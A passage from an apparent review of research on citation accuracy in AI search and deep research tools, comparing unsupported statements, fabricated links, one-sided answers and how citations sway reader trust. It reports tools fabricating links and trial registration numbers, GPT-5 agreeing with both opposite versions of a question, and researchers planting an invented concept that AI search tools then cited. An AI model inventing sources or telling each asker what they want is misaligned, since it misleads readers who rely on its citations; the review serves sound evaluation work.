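Deep research agents produce far more statements and citations than a search summary. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, gave 303 questions to nine public search and deep research tools in August 2025. Of these questions, 168 were about debates and 135 came from experts in various fields. GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement, and its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ones. The table shows five of the tools:

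| Tool | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Citations that supported their statement | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

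The most extreme figures are doubtful. Perplexity's reports averaged 30 statements and about six citations. If 58% of the citations were accurate, each report had three or four accurate ones on average. But only about seven statements per report counted as relevant, and if 97.5% of those were unsupported, there was only one supported statement for every six reports. Both figures can be right only if nearly all of the accurate citations belonged to statements that GPT-5 considered irrelevant.

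Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 language models on 130 research questions. They ran the models in a research agent they had built, so the results apply to the models rather than to finished products. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts. Across the 11 proprietary models, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the factual check.

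The factual check was strict. The team applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences, though it may not have been meant to cover them. Uncertain cases also counted as failures. The team calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions but didn't report how often its decisions matched people's.

More searching made the citations less accurate. When the team raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share that passed the factual check fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The results for links and topics hardly changed. The researchers think the models confused facts from different pages as the material grew. If so, the long searches that distinguish deep research from ordinary search could make its citations less reliable.

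### Which failures would WebGPT's quotations prevent?

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three tests of a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. An answer whose citations pass all three can still mislead by presenting only one side of the evidence.

WebGPT's matched quotations rule out links that don't exist. The stored extract also preserves the evidence if the page later disappears. Made-up references have become less common, but the Tow Center still found tools fabricating links in 2025. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of research agents on unsolved biomedical questions, nearly all citations were real except those of one model, GLM-5.1, which mostly invented the registration numbers of clinical trials.

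Pages that don't support the claim are a much bigger problem. Among 4,649 real citations in *OpenBioRQ*, 37.4% fully supported the claim and 46.7% supported part of it. The remaining 15.9% led to the wrong paper, or 10.6% according to a second judge model. In an example from Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice. WebGPT could have written the same sentence, but with the extract beside it, a reader could have noticed the mismatch without opening a page.

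An exact quotation from an unreliable page is still unreliable. Southern reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (October 2026) that researchers had posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, although most of the researchers' posts on other topics had no such effect. Getting an invented term cited is easy because no genuine pages compete with it.

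Evidence on the general quality of sources is less alarming. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. Those cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the results on the first page, but the top three results scored slightly higher than the overviews. Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with the top five results for health questions, and also found a small advantage for ordinary search on four of six criteria. Among the tools tested in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), which used 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation, Perplexity cited the most credible sources.

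An answer can be one-sided even if its quotations match its sources. Venkit and colleagues counted an answer as one-sided if it didn't include statements both for and against the position in the question. By this measure, every tool in the table above was one-sided on more than half of the debate questions. In one case, GPT-5's deep research mode answered two opposite versions of the same question and agreed with each. But some questions, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, invite a one-sided answer. The measure also covers only the text of the answer, so it can't show whether the tool found opposing evidence and left it out.

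### Do citations help readers?

The WebGPT team worried that references lend answers undeserved authority, a problem made more serious because most readers seem not to check them. Agnoli and colleagues cite Pew Research Center research in which Google users rarely checked an AI Overview against its sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews cut clicks on unpaid search results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%, while users reported no greater satisfaction. Readers who don't click through usually miss errors in the citations, though they aren't necessarily relying too much on the overview, since someone who wants to know when a match starts may not need a source.

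Citations also raise trust before anyone has checked them. A 2025 experiment reported by Agnoli and colleagues found that people trust a language model's answers more when they include citations. In *Search Arena*, people preferred answers with more citations even when the cited pages didn't support the claims.

The 2023 audit supports the same conclusion. Its judges rated each answer's usefulness before they examined the citations, and the engines with less precise citations got higher ratings. The correlation was −0.96, but it comes from only four engines, whose usefulness scores were all between 4.3 and 4.7. This result can't show that bad citations make an answer seem more useful, but it does suggest that readers can't judge the citations from a first impression of the answer.

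Overviews with citations were no more accurate or complete than those without in a test by Agnoli and colleagues, so citations don't seem to justify extra trust. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against criteria written by doctors. Those with citations earned 39.2% of the available points, compared with 40.4% for those without. Among the overviews with citations, the share of supported statements had no relationship to the score. Gemini may write some answers from memory and then find pages to cite, which could explain this, but the team couldn't test it. Many unsupported statements are probably true, since 91% of the overviews in Oumi's test answered the question correctly, but readers can't confirm them from the sources provided.

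Citations can still help people who use them, as the extracts helped WebGPT's labellers. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (2026), some doctors in the United States and the Netherlands reported checking the references that a model gave them, and one used Perplexity for that reason. They described judging whether the source was reputable and its methods were sound, which would identify an unreliable page but not a reputable one that doesn't support the claim.

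Checking every claim takes time that few readers have. The crowd workers in the 2023 audit spent about four minutes on each answer with citations. In the tests by Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5's deep research reports averaged 142 statements and 1.4 citations per statement, or about 200 citations per report. At an assumed 30 seconds per citation, a full check would take more than an hour and a half. Readers would spend much of that time finding the relevant passage on each page, which a reader of WebGPT's answers doesn't have to do.
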